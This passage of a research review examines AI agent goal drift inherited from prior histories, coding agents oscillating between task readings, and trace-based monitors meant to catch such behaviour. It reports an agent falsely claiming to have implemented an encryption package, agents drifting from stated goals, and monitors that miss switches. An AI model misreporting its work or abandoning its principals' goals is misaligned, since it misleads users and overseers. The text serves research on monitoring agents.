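An agent may also take over a history in which another agent has already abandoned the goal. Arike and colleagues tested this with their simulated portfolio managers. In 240 runs that required a planned change of goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted by buying the wrong stocks, but it sometimes did when it continued histories written by GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude's histories. Most of these differences were not statistically significant.

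The researchers ran two other tests to see why earlier behaviour might matter. When they replaced the first phase with one long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift increased with the number of replies. Agents therefore seemed to be copying a pattern rather than losing track of a distant instruction. But an agent that copies random text can't trade at all and gets the maximum drift score, so the second test doesn't show that agents were drawn to a rival goal.

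Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They measured drift separately at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

If 80% of the budget is in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones, the drift score is 0.2. Unlike the cumulative score in the 2025 study, this score returns to zero if the agent fully recovers.

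Every model except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift from its goal of maximising profit during 30 steps of pressure to abandon it. Each model then took over from GPT-4o mini after a 30-step run in which it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted the pressure on their own, but they continued the inherited drift. This was unjustified because the system prompt still stated the original goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal.

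In another test, the agent's instructions were to reduce emissions first and then switch to profit. GPT-4o mini handled the first phase and ten more steps before another model took over. Most models recognised that the goal was now profit and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old environmental stocks. After a 32-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps.

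An agent's own history can also keep it from switching goals when it should. In one experiment, models had a profit goal for 15 steps before the system prompt was rewritten to require lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

These results may not generalise far. The takeover test under pressure used a single GPT-4o mini history. The effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

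### How half-finished code could bring back a reading

When one coding agent takes over from another, it inherits files and messages, or sometimes only files. *Handoff Debt* (2026) points out that the new agent may have to infer the earlier agent's intentions from an incomplete command history and scratch files.

In *SWE-Residual* (2026), agents continued faulty work left by another agent. They could always have discarded it and started again, but none did. One agent reported implementing an encryption package, although it had left a necessary file unchanged. When the same agent started from clean code, it changed that file.

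Inherited code isn't always a handicap. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) found that agents rarely repaired inherited test failures. But when the inherited code passed all earlier tests, agents succeeded 56.6% of the time with code written by agents and 54.3% with code written by the project's developers. Even then, passing tests isn't enough to decide between A and B, since the same test can pass under both.

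Half-finished code for reading A could pull a later agent back to A. This is an inference by analogy, and none of these studies tested it. Suppose an agent moves the session project from A to B but leaves behind a comment, a help page and an unused function based on A, in which the clock starts at login. These leftovers resemble the environmental stocks that models kept after the goal had changed. Anything that sends an agent back to the old files, including repeated requests to refactor, could make it read them again.

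A rough calculation shows how they might add up. If the agent treats each leftover as separate evidence, then:

odds of A = odds of A without the leftovers × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Each L is how many times more likely that leftover would be if A were the right reading than if B were. Suppose the agent would otherwise choose A 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4), and each of the three leftovers doubles the odds. The odds become 8 to 4, so the agent now chooses A 67% of the time. The numbers are invented, but they also show how this reasoning can go wrong. All three leftovers come from the same earlier choice, so counting them separately counts that choice three times.

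Code that supports both readings could also make switching more frequent. In the redrawing model, the agent is expected to switch most often when A and B are equally likely, and a half-finished conversion from A to B may bring it close to that point. Finishing the conversion would remove much of the evidence for A.

If an agent switches from reading A to reading B, then returns to A because of leftover work it wrote earlier, the return would count as oscillation, since that work is not new to its trajectory. If a second agent takes over at B with only the files, it could build A from start to finish without switching, even though the project goes from A to B and back to A.

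## How often switching appears in agent traces

Nobody seems to have published how often coding agents switch between conflicting readings of a task. As of December 2026, trace studies mostly count what software can extract automatically, such as repeated edits, deleted code that reappears and changes of approach. Badertdinov and Golubev, for example, counted how often agents repeated a failed action, but they didn't count undone edits or examine the agents' reasoning. The published rates are therefore for behaviour that may accompany switching but can also occur without it.

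### Repeated edits to the right code

Kim and colleagues collected 16,758 trajectories from seven models in three harnesses, using tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from PolyBench Verified, which also covers Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. For each failed run, they calculated what share of the files and functions changed by the correct fix the agent had opened, read and edited. If one of these shares was below half, they assigned the failure to that stage. In the remaining failures, the agent had opened, read and edited at least half of this code but still produced a wrong patch. These made up 60–69% of the five most capable models' failures in the SWE-Agent and OpenHands harnesses.

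They sorted 914 such failures further, all from SWE-Agent on SWE-bench Verified:

| Type of failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confused thrashing: three or more edits to the right file, with little resemblance to the correct fix | 266 | 29.1% |
| Near-correct corrupted: an edit close to the correct fix, which a later edit damaged | 97 | 10.6% |
| Right place, wrong logic | 302 | 33.0% |
| Wrong function in the right file | 161 | 17.6% |
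| Incomplete fix or missing edge case | 72 | 7.9% |
| No edit to the right file | 16 | 1.8% |

Kim and colleagues call the top two rows coherence collapse. These rows make up 39.7% of the failures, and the share ranges from 31.2% for GPT-5-mini to 48.5% for Qwen3-32B. In 455 similar failures on PolyBench, the share was 32.3%.

The rule for detecting confused thrashing doesn't check whether an agent returns to an earlier reading, although the category sounds similar to switching between readings. An agent that tries three different wrong fixes in a row meets the rule, and so does one that builds a single wrong fix in three steps. The paper also says that none of the edits in these runs survives in the final patch, but its detailed sorting rule doesn't check this.

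The labels are fairly reliable for what they measure. A second author sorted 100 of the failures into three broad categories without seeing the rule's output, and matched the rule's label on 90 of them. The author labelled the other ten as coherence collapse, but the rule did not. With small changes to the rule's thresholds, the share of failures labelled coherence collapse ranged from 36% to 56%.

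The paper's example of confused thrashing is a Django bug about dates with two-digit years. Django treated years below 70 as 20xx and the rest as 19xx. The correct fix makes the century depend on the current date, so that a year that seems more than 50 years ahead belongs to the previous century. GPT-5 found the right file and tried to edit it four times:

| Turn | What GPT-5 did |
|---|---|
| 22 | Replaced the year calculation with code that extracts the month and day |
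| 28 | Reverted that edit and rewrote the year parsing, without the 50-year rule |
| 34 | Tried another edit, which failed because the text it wanted to replace wasn't there |
| 42 | Failed again for the same reason |

The final patch changed only an unrelated file that handles database migrations. The agent undid its own work at turn 28, but nothing in the example suggests that it read the bug report in two conflicting ways. It had trouble writing the fix and then editing the file. Only two of the four edits went through, so the rule must also count failed attempts, and clumsy use of the editing tool can therefore look like thrashing.

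An agent can also lose a correct program without changing its reading of the task. In five of the 97 near-correct runs, the agent wrote exactly the correct fix and then lost it. Kim and colleagues confirmed that all five fixes passed the tests. In one run, Qwen3-32B correctly added a check for a missing maximum length in Django. Fourteen steps later it tried to make the same fix again, but replaced a larger block of code and deleted a line that set the database's text-sorting rules. Its final patch contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

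The 266 thrashing runs are 7.6% of the 3,500 SWE-Agent runs on this benchmark. Switching could be more common than this, because the researchers didn't classify successful runs, which can also contain switches.

### Do longer runs contain more of it?

Among the 914 failures, confused thrashing rose from 10.5% in the shortest quarter of runs to 52.9% in the longest, while near-correct failures stayed at about 10–11% throughout. Kim and colleagues think the thrashing probably lengthens the runs, rather than longer runs causing the thrashing.

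Part of the rise may also come from the definition, because a longer run gives an agent more chances to make a third edit. If an agent has a 1 in 20 chance of editing the right file at each step, it will make at least three such edits in 19% of 30-step runs and 58% of 60-step runs, even though its behaviour is the same in both.

Task difficulty complicates the comparison further. *Beyond Resolution Rates* analysed 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents that had attempted the same 500 tasks, and compared the length of successful and failed runs in two ways:

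| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Same agent, different tasks | Failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by 14.0% to 111.9% |
| Same task, different agents | Successful runs were longer on 263 of 416 tasks (63%), averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 |

Every agent took more steps on harder tasks, which could explain why its failures were longer. On the same task, the agents that succeeded tended to take more steps than those that failed. But this compares different agents, and the better ones may simply be more thorough. Each agent also attempted each task only once. Still, the reversal means that length alone is a poor sign of trouble. It also means we can't use the increase in thrashing with length to predict how often an agent would switch if the same task took longer.

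The length of a run reveals little about what the agent did, as one pair of runs in the study shows. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4 worked on the same Django bug in the same harness and took 37 and 36 steps. Claude solved it with one edit, while GPT-4 edited the right file repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors, and never ran the project's tests. A count of repeated edits would flag the GPT-4 run as possible switching, but the syntax errors are enough to explain most of those edits.

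### Agents that remove and restore their own code

Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) measured reversals more directly in *Your Wish Is My Commit*. They gave Codex and Claude Code 60 small Java programs that were already clean (50 standard algorithms and 10 high-scoring student projects). A simulated user then asked the agent ten times to refactor each program, that is, to improve its structure without changing what it does. Across five models, the agents left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 turns.

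The researchers tracked named code elements, mainly classes and methods, from turn to turn. Let N₀ be the elements in the original program, Nₜ those present after turn t, and Dₜ those deleted during turn t. Cₜ contains the elements changed in turn t, and Hₜ₋₁ those changed in any earlier turn. Three of their measures are:

removed additions = sum over all turns of |Dₜ \ N₀|

delete-and-restore loops = number of elements in Nᵢ, not in Nⱼ, and in Nₖ again, for some i < j < k

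repeated edits = average over turns 2 to 10 of |Cₜ ∩ Hₜ₋₁| / |Cₜ|

A turn without changes counts as zero in the last formula. Suppose an agent adds a method on turn 2, deletes it on turn 4, restores it on turn 6 and deletes it again on turn 8. That gives two removed additions and one delete-and-restore loop. If the agent restored the method again on turn 10, the loop count would still be one, because the formula counts each element at most once.

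These are the averages for the 50 algorithm programs:

| Model | First turn without an edit | Removed additions | Delete-and-restore loops | Repeated edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 3 | 3.72 | 0.02 | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 5 | 2.38 | 0.02 | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Near 10 | 1.5 | Below 1.32 | 22.9–25.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Near 10 | 7.78 | 1.32 | 22.9–25.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 (never stopped earlier) | 13.0 | Below 1.32 | 22.9–25.5% |

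In the student projects, repeated edits were below 4% for the Claude models and 12.7–17.6% for the three GPT models. The paper doesn't give separate figures for each GPT model.

Agents removed something they had added much more often than they restored something they had deleted. GPT-5.4 added an average of 47.9 elements per program and later removed about 27% as many. Some of these removals may only be renamings, because the formula as written counts a renamed method as one deletion and one addition.

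Opus had the fewest repeated edits. It usually stopped early but resumed when the user asked again, and after its first stop it changed 6.69 times as many lines as the original program contained. On the student projects, it edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it indicated that no change was needed.

More reasoning did not reduce switching in the only test of whether it would, which covered one model and one small program. Jiang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on a binary-search program ten times at each of five effort settings, and higher effort led to more removed additions and more restored code. On ordinary bug reports, Badertdinov and Golubev found that raising Claude Opus 4.8 from low to extra-high effort in Claude Code increased its actions from 31.3 to 54.4 per run. More than half of the extra actions were exploring and reading, and the number of actions after the last useful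 edit or passing test fell slightly. Higher effort may well have different effects when an agent has a bug to fix than when it has nothing useful left to do.

The bigger limitation is that the researchers designed the user as a worst case. This user never said what to change or why, and never accepted that the code was good enough. An agent that complied ten times had to keep finding something to change, and undoing an earlier choice was an easy way to do that. Reversals became more common when a simulated expert gave concrete directions, and agents also kept editing large open-source projects, so the behaviour isn't limited to one prompt or to small programs. But developers rarely ask for ten rounds of refactoring on finished code, so these rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary work.

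The reversals also don't show that the agent changed its reading of the task. Refactoring is supposed to preserve behaviour, so an agent that splits a method in two and later merges it again has reversed a choice about style.

### Why deleted code comes back

The rate is even higher in evolutionary coding agents, which keep a collection of candidate programs, ask a model to change one, score the result, and use the scores to choose what to change next. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs of 100 iterations each on mathematics and competitive programming problems. In the median run, about 30% of the lines a model added repeated lines deleted from the same program's ancestors, typically about five iterations earlier.

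The main text describes these lines as identical to the deleted ones, character for character. But according to an appendix, the 30% also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, and changes to comments and spacing, so the share of exact repeats is probably lower.

The rate rose during 118 of the 121 runs, at a median of 0.3 percentage points per iteration, or about 30 points over a full run. Some increase is inevitable because deleted lines accumulate, so each new line has more chances to match one. The way the harness requests changes also matters. On one programming problem, lines that returned with different numbers made up 20% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's code changes when it wrote edits, but 2% when it rewrote the whole program.

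In one run, the agent was trying to place points so that the smallest triangle between them was as large as possible. Its program used a "cooling rate", which controls how quickly the program stops accepting worse placements. The agent changed this rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored 0.99992 a few iterations later, then removed and restored it once more. It was searching for a good setting, and its goal never changed. Trying the same value twice may waste effort, but it doesn't mean the agent has misunderstood the task.

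Debugging can leave the same pattern in a trace. An agent might remove a check to see whether a test still fails, then restore the check after learning that it didn't cause the failure.

Restoring an older version can also be a response to evidence. In *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026), a coding agent revised strategies for several games over more than 300 iterations. Thirteen of its commits restored an earlier strategy, and it promoted and demoted one component twice within eight iterations. The agent tested another rule without letting it affect play, then put the rule into use, withdrew it, and brought it back with a safeguard. Of the 527 commits that changed strategy code, 493 also changed tests, so the agent was probably reacting to how the strategies performed at least some of the time.

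Code can alternate between two versions even when no agent changes its reading of its task. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) had two agents with separate tasks take turns editing the same files. It defines a "redo" as a run where one agent removes at least three lines that the other had added, and the other restores them on its next turn. Agents often mistook their partner's edits for a failed attempt at their own task. The researchers expected the edit history to discourage such reversals, but it also helped agents restore their own earlier versions.

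### Changes of approach

Studies of machine-learning work count returns to a whole earlier approach, which resemble switching between readings more closely than repeated lines do. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people and agents in seven Kaggle machine-learning competitions. The agents were Codex and MLEvolve, an evolutionary system, both running on GPT-5.4-mini for up to twelve hours. The study counted a version as a return if it resembled an earlier version more than the one just before it, with something dissimilar between it and the earlier version.

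| | Edits that changed direction | Returns to an earlier approach |
|---|---|---|
| People | 25% | 9% of eligible versions, for top competitors |
| Codex | 9% | One in all runs |
| MLEvolve | 58% | None |

Changing direction here means changing the type of model, how the program represents its data, the objective or the validation method. MLEvolve changed direction constantly but never returned to an earlier one, while Codex mostly refined its existing approach. However, MLEvolve's lines of development averaged only 5.4 versions, so it had few chances to return.

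When the top human competitors returned to an earlier version, 78% of those returns led to a better score than that version had. Yan and colleagues therefore treat the agents' lack of returns as a weakness. A harness that prevented every return would also prevent useful ones.

MLEvolve is also an evolutionary agent, yet its result differs sharply from the 30% figure. Such agents may often restore individual lines but almost never return to an earlier approach. This is tentative because the tasks and models differed, but it is a good reason not to use restored lines as a measure of restored readings.

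In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that agents kept to their approach even more consistently. They studied 1,338 runs in which Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode had ten hours to improve a small language model. The agents changed their training method, data source or sequence of stages between consecutive training experiments in only 74 of 3,557 cases (2.1%). They must have returned to an earlier approach less often than that, because the first change in any run can't be a return.

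In a follow-up experiment, a second agent reviewed Claude Code's work and suggested changes. Claude Code adopted all 22 suggestions that fitted its current strategy and none of the 21 that would have changed it. When a person told it to switch strategies partway through, it scored up to 17.44 points higher than when it continued on its own. This persistence resembles the stable wrong readings that repeated runs often show, although the agents kept to a method rather than an interpretation of the request.

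Some evidence links frequent changes of method with failure. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), where agents operate a computer, MiniMax M3 switched between writing code and using the screen more often than three other models did, and scored zero on 45% of its runs. Liu and colleagues found more backtracking in coding runs that didn't fix the bug. Weaker models and harder tasks could explain both results.

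### What the true rate could be

The session project, where the agent goes from A to B and back, shows how differently these measures would treat the same return:

| Measure | What it would record |
|---|---|
| Confused thrashing (Kim and colleagues) | Nothing if the user wanted A, because the final program is correct |
| Delete-and-restore loops (Jiang and colleagues) | Zero, if the agent rewrites the test without deleting it |
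| Repeated lines (Pelleriti and colleagues) | The restored lines of the test |
| Returns to an approach (Yan and colleagues) | Probably none, because the versions differ by only a few lines |

Only the count of repeated lines would reliably detect a return to an earlier reading, but it also counts every retried number and restored comment. Adding or averaging the published rates would be meaningless because they have different denominators (failed runs, programs, lines and versions) and an unknown share of each has nothing to do with readings.

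The true rate of oscillation could be close to zero on ordinary bug reports. None of these studies documents an agent that built one reading, built a conflicting one and went back without new information, and evidence from machine-learning work suggests agents change course too rarely. But the rate could be considerable in long runs on unclear requests, which none of the studies tested. It probably also varies a lot between models, since GPT-5.4 removed almost nine times as many of its own additions as GPT-5.5 under identical conditions.

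A fairly small study could narrow this range. If about 300 long runs on unclear requests showed no oscillation, the rate would be below 1% with 95% confidence, as with Richter and Papadakis's matching programs. If the labellers caught only 60% of the oscillating runs, as Wei's annotator did with phase boundaries, the study would need about 500 runs.

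## Detecting switches from logs

Labelling 300 long runs by hand would take a lot of work, so software that picks out runs that may contain a switch would help. Most existing detectors look for agents that are stuck or about to fail. The simplest compare commands as text, and the most elaborate ask a language model to read the whole trace. None of the detectors below tracks which reading of the task the agent is implementing.

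### Repeated commands

The simplest detectors need only the list of commands. Mehta flagged a run if some sequence of three commands repeated at least three times. This 3-gram loop detector caught all five tasks on which Gemini 3.1 Pro never submitted a patch, and it raised no false alarms on Claude or GPT-5. In all five runs of one of those tasks, Gemini cycled through the same search and read commands until it reached the 250-step limit, without editing anything. A rule that flagged runs of more than 245 steps caught four of the five tasks.

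Five out of five is a small sample, compatible with a true detection rate as low as 48% (the lower end of the 95% confidence interval). The detector also can't find an agent that builds the wrong reading without showing signs of trouble. Mehta found that silent semantic failures tended to occur in shorter runs, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.26) and may only reflect differences between models, since GPT-5 and Llama 4 had both the shortest runs and the most silent failures.

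In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) tested a similar rule in ToolPulse, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. The rule fires when an agent makes the same call with the same arguments three times in a row. The pilot version fired after two. But in the pilot's unassisted runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeated a call on three occasions, and each time it did something else at the next step. The researchers therefore raised the threshold to give agents one more chance to correct themselves.

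Popular agent frameworks also rely on simple rules. *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) reports that LangGraph stops an agent after 25 steps by default, and that OpenHands checks for five patterns that suggest an agent is stuck. Such rules can easily flag ordinary work as a loop, for example when an agent runs the same tests after every edit. They would also miss the switches in the session project, because the command that turns a setting on differs from the one that turns it off.

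### Patterns in the sequence of actions

Liu and colleagues turn each trajectory into a graph of the agent's actions, leaving out its reasoning. Each distinct action, meaning a command with its arguments, is a node, and an arrow leads from each action to the next. If the agent repeats an earlier action, the arrow leads back to that action's node and closes a cycle. The researchers define oscillation as one or more such cycles without real progress.

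Their definition would probably miss the return in the session project. At point 3 the agent turns on saving at every request, and at point 5 it turns it off, but these are different commands and therefore different nodes. A cycle of edits would appear only if the agent switched to B again at point 6 with exactly the same edit as at point 3. The graph might contain other cycles before then because the agent keeps reopening the settings file, but so might the graph of an agent that never switched.

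A second pattern, EditReversion, is closer to what we need. It occurs when an agent undoes an edit that had been applied successfully, and it was more common in runs that failed to fix the bug. In the paper's example, DeepSeek-V3 edited a file, saw tests fail and restored the original. The test failures justified restoring the file, so a detector of unexplained returns should ignore this case.

Liu and colleagues also built a monitor that updates the graph while the agent works. It checks for oscillation, skipped phases (such as submitting a patch without testing it) and long stretches in one phase. When it detects oscillation or a skipped phase, it replaces the latest step in the agent's history with a short message. For oscillation, the message is an instruction to summarise what is failing and choose one decisive next step.

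They tested the monitor on 86 bug reports that had repeatedly caused such problems. The arrows show the change from runs without the monitor to runs with it:

| Model | Tasks | Runs with oscillation | Steps per run | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 100% → 5.9% | 38.1 → 26.6 | 11.8% → 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 100% → 0% | 41.4 → 28.3 | 8.7% → 21.7% |
| Devstral-Small | 46 | 100% → 8.9% | 99.5 → 39.6 | 10.9% → 17.8% |

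These percentages correspond to about 9 solved tasks without the monitor and 19 with it, but part of the gain could come from scoring that favoured the monitor. Without the monitor, a task counted as solved only if the agent solved it in every repeat run that showed the problem, while with the monitor a single successful run seems to have been enough. An agent that solves a task 40% of the time would solve it in both of two runs only 16% of the time.

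Part of the drop in oscillation may also come from how it is counted. The monitor deletes the step that closes a cycle and updates the graph to match, so a blocked repetition presumably no longer counts as oscillation or as a step. The paper describes 94.1% of the monitored runs as free of problems, but this can only mean free of oscillation, since about 13% of monitored runs still skipped a phase.

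*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) uses the same kind of graph in a newer monitor, LivePlan. It distinguishes loops of actions from "thought oscillation", in which a pattern of reasoning repeats without meaningful progress. Thought oscillation is closer to wavering between readings, but an agent can also repeat its reasoning about a bug without changing its reading of the task. *Cadence* (2026) points out that someone has to adjust LivePlan's mapping from actions to phases by hand for every new agent.

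ToolPulse also has rules for looser patterns, in which the commands need not be identical:

| Rule | Fires when | Alarms judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| Functional cycle | The same sequence of action types, such as search, edit and failed test, occurs three times in a row | 29 of 48 (60%) |
| Strategic fixation | Three consecutive stretches of the run look alike in features such as tool, arguments, errors and length of output | 1,134 of 1,841 (62%) |
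| Failure inertia | A call fails twice with the same error, and the agent changed nothing in between | 110 of 154 (71%) |

A language model judged each alarm using up to eight steps before it and three after it. These figures therefore measure how often the model judged an alarm correct, but not how many problems the rules missed. Yang and colleagues note that agents often have good reasons to repeat themselves or let a command fail, such as reproducing a bug or testing a hypothesis.

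After an alarm, ToolPulse sent the agent a reminder or advice. Agents made a substantive change after 699 of the 1,134 valid alarms for strategic fixation, though some might have done so anyway. The number of bugs fixed barely changed. Agents fixed 101 of 270 without ToolPulse and 99 to 105 with it, depending on the kind of message. This comparison used one run per task in every condition, so it is fairer than the one for Liu's monitor. However, it also includes tasks that raised no alarm, which would dilute any benefit.

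### Mismatch between intent and action

An agent's stated purpose is better evidence of its reading than the commands alone. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, built AgentScope, which converts each step into a record of its purpose, reasoning, action and result. It then uses a language model to check the records against formal rules. One rule looks for actions that don't fit the step before:

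mismatch = for some action step t, not aligned(purpose of step t − 1, action at step t)

The function "aligned" sends the language model the stated purpose, the tool and its arguments. The model returns yes or no with a reason and, if no, the kind of mismatch, such as a misused tool or imagined progress.

Another rule looks for loops by comparing neighbouring stretches of k steps:

loop = for some t, steps t to t + k − 1 repeat steps t − k to t − 1 without observable progress

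Here too, a language model decides whether the second stretch repeats the first, so the wording can differ.

In the session project, the mismatch rule would not fire at point 3 if the agent wrote that it wanted to keep active users logged in and then turned on the setting that does so. The action fits the purpose stated one step earlier. It contradicts the purpose the agent stated hours before, but the rule doesn't check that one. The loop rule would miss the return to A at point 5 because the work on B separates the two stretches of work on A. It could fire after A B A B, when the cycle has repeated, but by then the agent has switched three times.

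AgentScope checks for ten types of failure, then selects the one that best explains the bad outcome. In tests on 303 runs with a planted fault, it found the exact step in 28–35% of runs and the right type of failure in 42–46%, depending on the model. When GPT-4o or GPT-5.1 read the whole trace at once, they found the step in only 2–4% of runs and the type in 18–21%.

There are no separate accuracy figures for loops and mismatches. All the test runs had failed, so the false-alarm rate on successful runs is also unknown. I expect the mismatch rule to flag some sensible detours, such as an agent that says it will change a setting but opens the relevant test first.

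Checking for loops was the slowest part, at about 85 seconds per trace, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidate stretches. A full diagnosis took about 25 seconds for a 4-step trace and 750 seconds for a 120-step trace. For a run that lasts hours, checking only the steps near relevant edits would probably make sense.

### Model judges that read the trace

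Pandya and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge to read entire traces and flag what they call strained coherence, where the agent explicitly acknowledges a conflict and then acts without resolving it. Gathering more evidence, arguing for one side or revising the plan counts as resolving it. For each flag, the judge quotes the acknowledgment and the action, names the type of conflict and gives a confidence score from 1 to 5.

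In one flagged run, the task specified that no other variable caused the variable U. The agent's algorithm returned two arrows pointing into U. The agent wrote that this contradicted the task, then reversed the arrows without investigating why the algorithm had produced them.

The researchers tested the judge on 44 runs by an agent based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Of the 16 flagged runs, 15 failed (94%), compared with 13 of the 28 unflagged ones (46%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). A much simpler method did nearly as well. Pandya and colleagues counted words such as "however", "but" and "wait" in the agent's reasoning, and 14 of the 16 runs with the most such words failed.

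The judge has other weaknesses:

- No person checked whether the flagged passages really showed strained coherence. The study shows only that flags predict failure.
- In flagged runs that failed, the first flag came 84% of the way through the run at the median. That is late for a warning, though it matters less for analysing old logs.
- With a second model, Gemma4-31B, 75% of flagged runs and 55% of unflagged ones failed, which could be chance (p = 0.31). Thirteen of the 43 Gemma runs contained no reasoning text for the judge to read.

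Most false alarms were cases where an agent expressed doubt and then dealt with it properly. In all three flagged Gemma runs that succeeded, the agent hedged or double-checked before resolving the problem.

Such a judge could catch an agent that notes that its new code contradicts the old plan but carries on anyway. It would miss a switch that the agent never mentions, perhaps because compaction removed the old plan. It would also not flag a switch that the agent justifies with a good argument, since an argument counts as a resolution.

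*Wink* describes a system in use at Meta in which a model periodically inspects the trace for three kinds of misbehaviour. One of these, "specification drift", is closer to a changed reading because the agent departs from the user's instructions. About 30% of trajectories contained at least one of the three kinds. The paper reports that Wink resolved 90% of the misbehaviours that needed only one intervention. According to *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), another model judged recovery from the earlier history, the intervention and the next 15 steps, so an intervention could still count as a success if the agent returned to the wrong reading after that.

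To avoid the cost of a judge, Khan and Khan trained simple classifiers to recognise loops, drift and stuck states from the internal activity of one layer of a small model. Given one degraded example and one healthy one, their best classifier ranked them correctly 84% of the time. But they had only 35 training examples with approximate labels, and the runs were six steps of reasoning with no coding, so the result is far from showing that this method can detect switches in a coding agent.

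### Testing which reading the code follows

The detectors so far look for signs of trouble in the agent's behaviour. When two readings conflict, it is often possible to run the code and see which one it follows:

1. List the readings that the request allows.
2. Write a test on which they give different results.
3. Run the test on each saved version of the code.
4. Compare the results with what the agent said it was doing.
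5. Mark the user messages, test results, newly opened files and compactions between versions.

In the session project, the test logs a user in at minute 0, has the user click something at minute 20, and sends another request at minute 35. Under reading A, the session ended at minute 30, so the user sees the login page. Under reading B, the click moved the deadline to minute 50, so the user is still logged in. The test takes a few seconds with a simulated clock.

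Two further checks prevent wrong labels. The click at minute 20 must work, because a version that logs everyone out immediately would otherwise be labeled A. A second user, who logs in and does nothing, must see the login page at minute 35, because a version with no timeout would otherwise be labeled B. Versions that fail either check, or don't run at all, get no label.

Here is what the procedure might find for the run in the session project:

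| Version after point | Test result | What the agent said | New since the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Login page (A) | "Sessions end 30 minutes after login" | The user's request |
| 2 | Login page (A) | "Added a test for the limit" | Nothing |
| 3 | Still logged in (B) | "Slow users shouldn't lose the form" | A compaction |
| 4 | Still logged in (B) | "The old test is out of date" | The old test failed |
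| 5 | Login page (A) | "Restored the 30-minute limit" | Nothing |

The labels A A B B A contain two switches, the second of which returns to reading A. The agent got no new information about the task before the second switch, so it counts as oscillation. It wouldn't count if the log recorded the agent finding the compliance document just beforehand. The compaction before point 3 may help explain the first switch, but it also gave the agent no new information about the task.

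The agent's statements help distinguish a switch from an accident. At point 3, the agent might have turned on the setting to fix the form without realising it also affects the timeout. Rewriting the test at point 4 is much stronger evidence than changing the setting that the agent had adopted B. If the agent's statements change but the test result doesn't, the agent may only have wavered.

One way to save time is to test only the versions in which a relevant file changed. This is safer than a binary search, which tests the first and last versions and then keeps halving the range between them. This run starts and ends with A, so a binary search would find no difference and stop, missing any switches in between.

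Unlike the delete-and-restore measure, this test doesn't depend on how the agent writes the code. It also shows which reading a steady run followed, so someone who knows the user wanted A can spot the mistake in a run labelled B B B B B.

The procedure combines known parts. For example, Richter and Papadakis also separated interpretations by comparing what programs do with the same inputs. But nobody seems to have tested the procedure as a whole. I think the hardest part will be listing the readings. If the agent built an unlisted third version, in which only submitting a form restarts the clock, the test would label it A because the user's click on a link at minute 20 would not restart the clock.

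Some readings concern how the agent works rather than what the program does. If the user asks the agent to leave the login code alone, for example, the changed files are better evidence of which reading it followed than any test of the program.

This procedure needs a log that records the state of the files after each change, including changes made by shell commands, and the text of every summary. A list of edits and a final patch may not be enough to rebuild the versions in between. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, concludes that even detailed logs don't necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

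### Why most alarms could be false

Even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms if oscillation is rare. Let π be the share of runs that oscillate, r the share of those runs that the detector finds (its recall), and f the share of other runs that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, is:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose 2% of runs oscillate, and the detector has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. Out of 1,000 runs, 20 oscillate and the detector finds 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the other 980. Only 18 of its 67 alarms are correct, a precision of about 27%.

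These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the true rate. With the same detector, precision changes a lot with how common oscillation is:

| Runs that oscillate | Correct alarms per 1,000 runs | False alarms per 1,000 runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% |

To reach 90% precision when 2% of runs oscillate, the detector could wrongly flag only about one steady run in 490.

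The same caution applies to the strained-coherence results. That judge flagged 15 of 28 failed runs and one of 16 successful ones, and its precision was 94% partly because most of the runs failed. If only 10% of runs failed and the judge flagged failed and successful runs at the same rates, about half of its flags would be wrong.

The test-based procedure is more likely to produce false alarms on long runs because it labels more versions of the code. One wrong B in a long stretch of A looks like a switch to B and a switch back. If each label has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, 18% of steady runs with 200 saved versions will contain at least one wrong label. Counting a switch only when two consecutive versions both have the new label would remove nearly all of these errors, but it would also miss switches that last for a single version. This rule wouldn't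 help if the same half-finished change breaks the test in several versions in a row.

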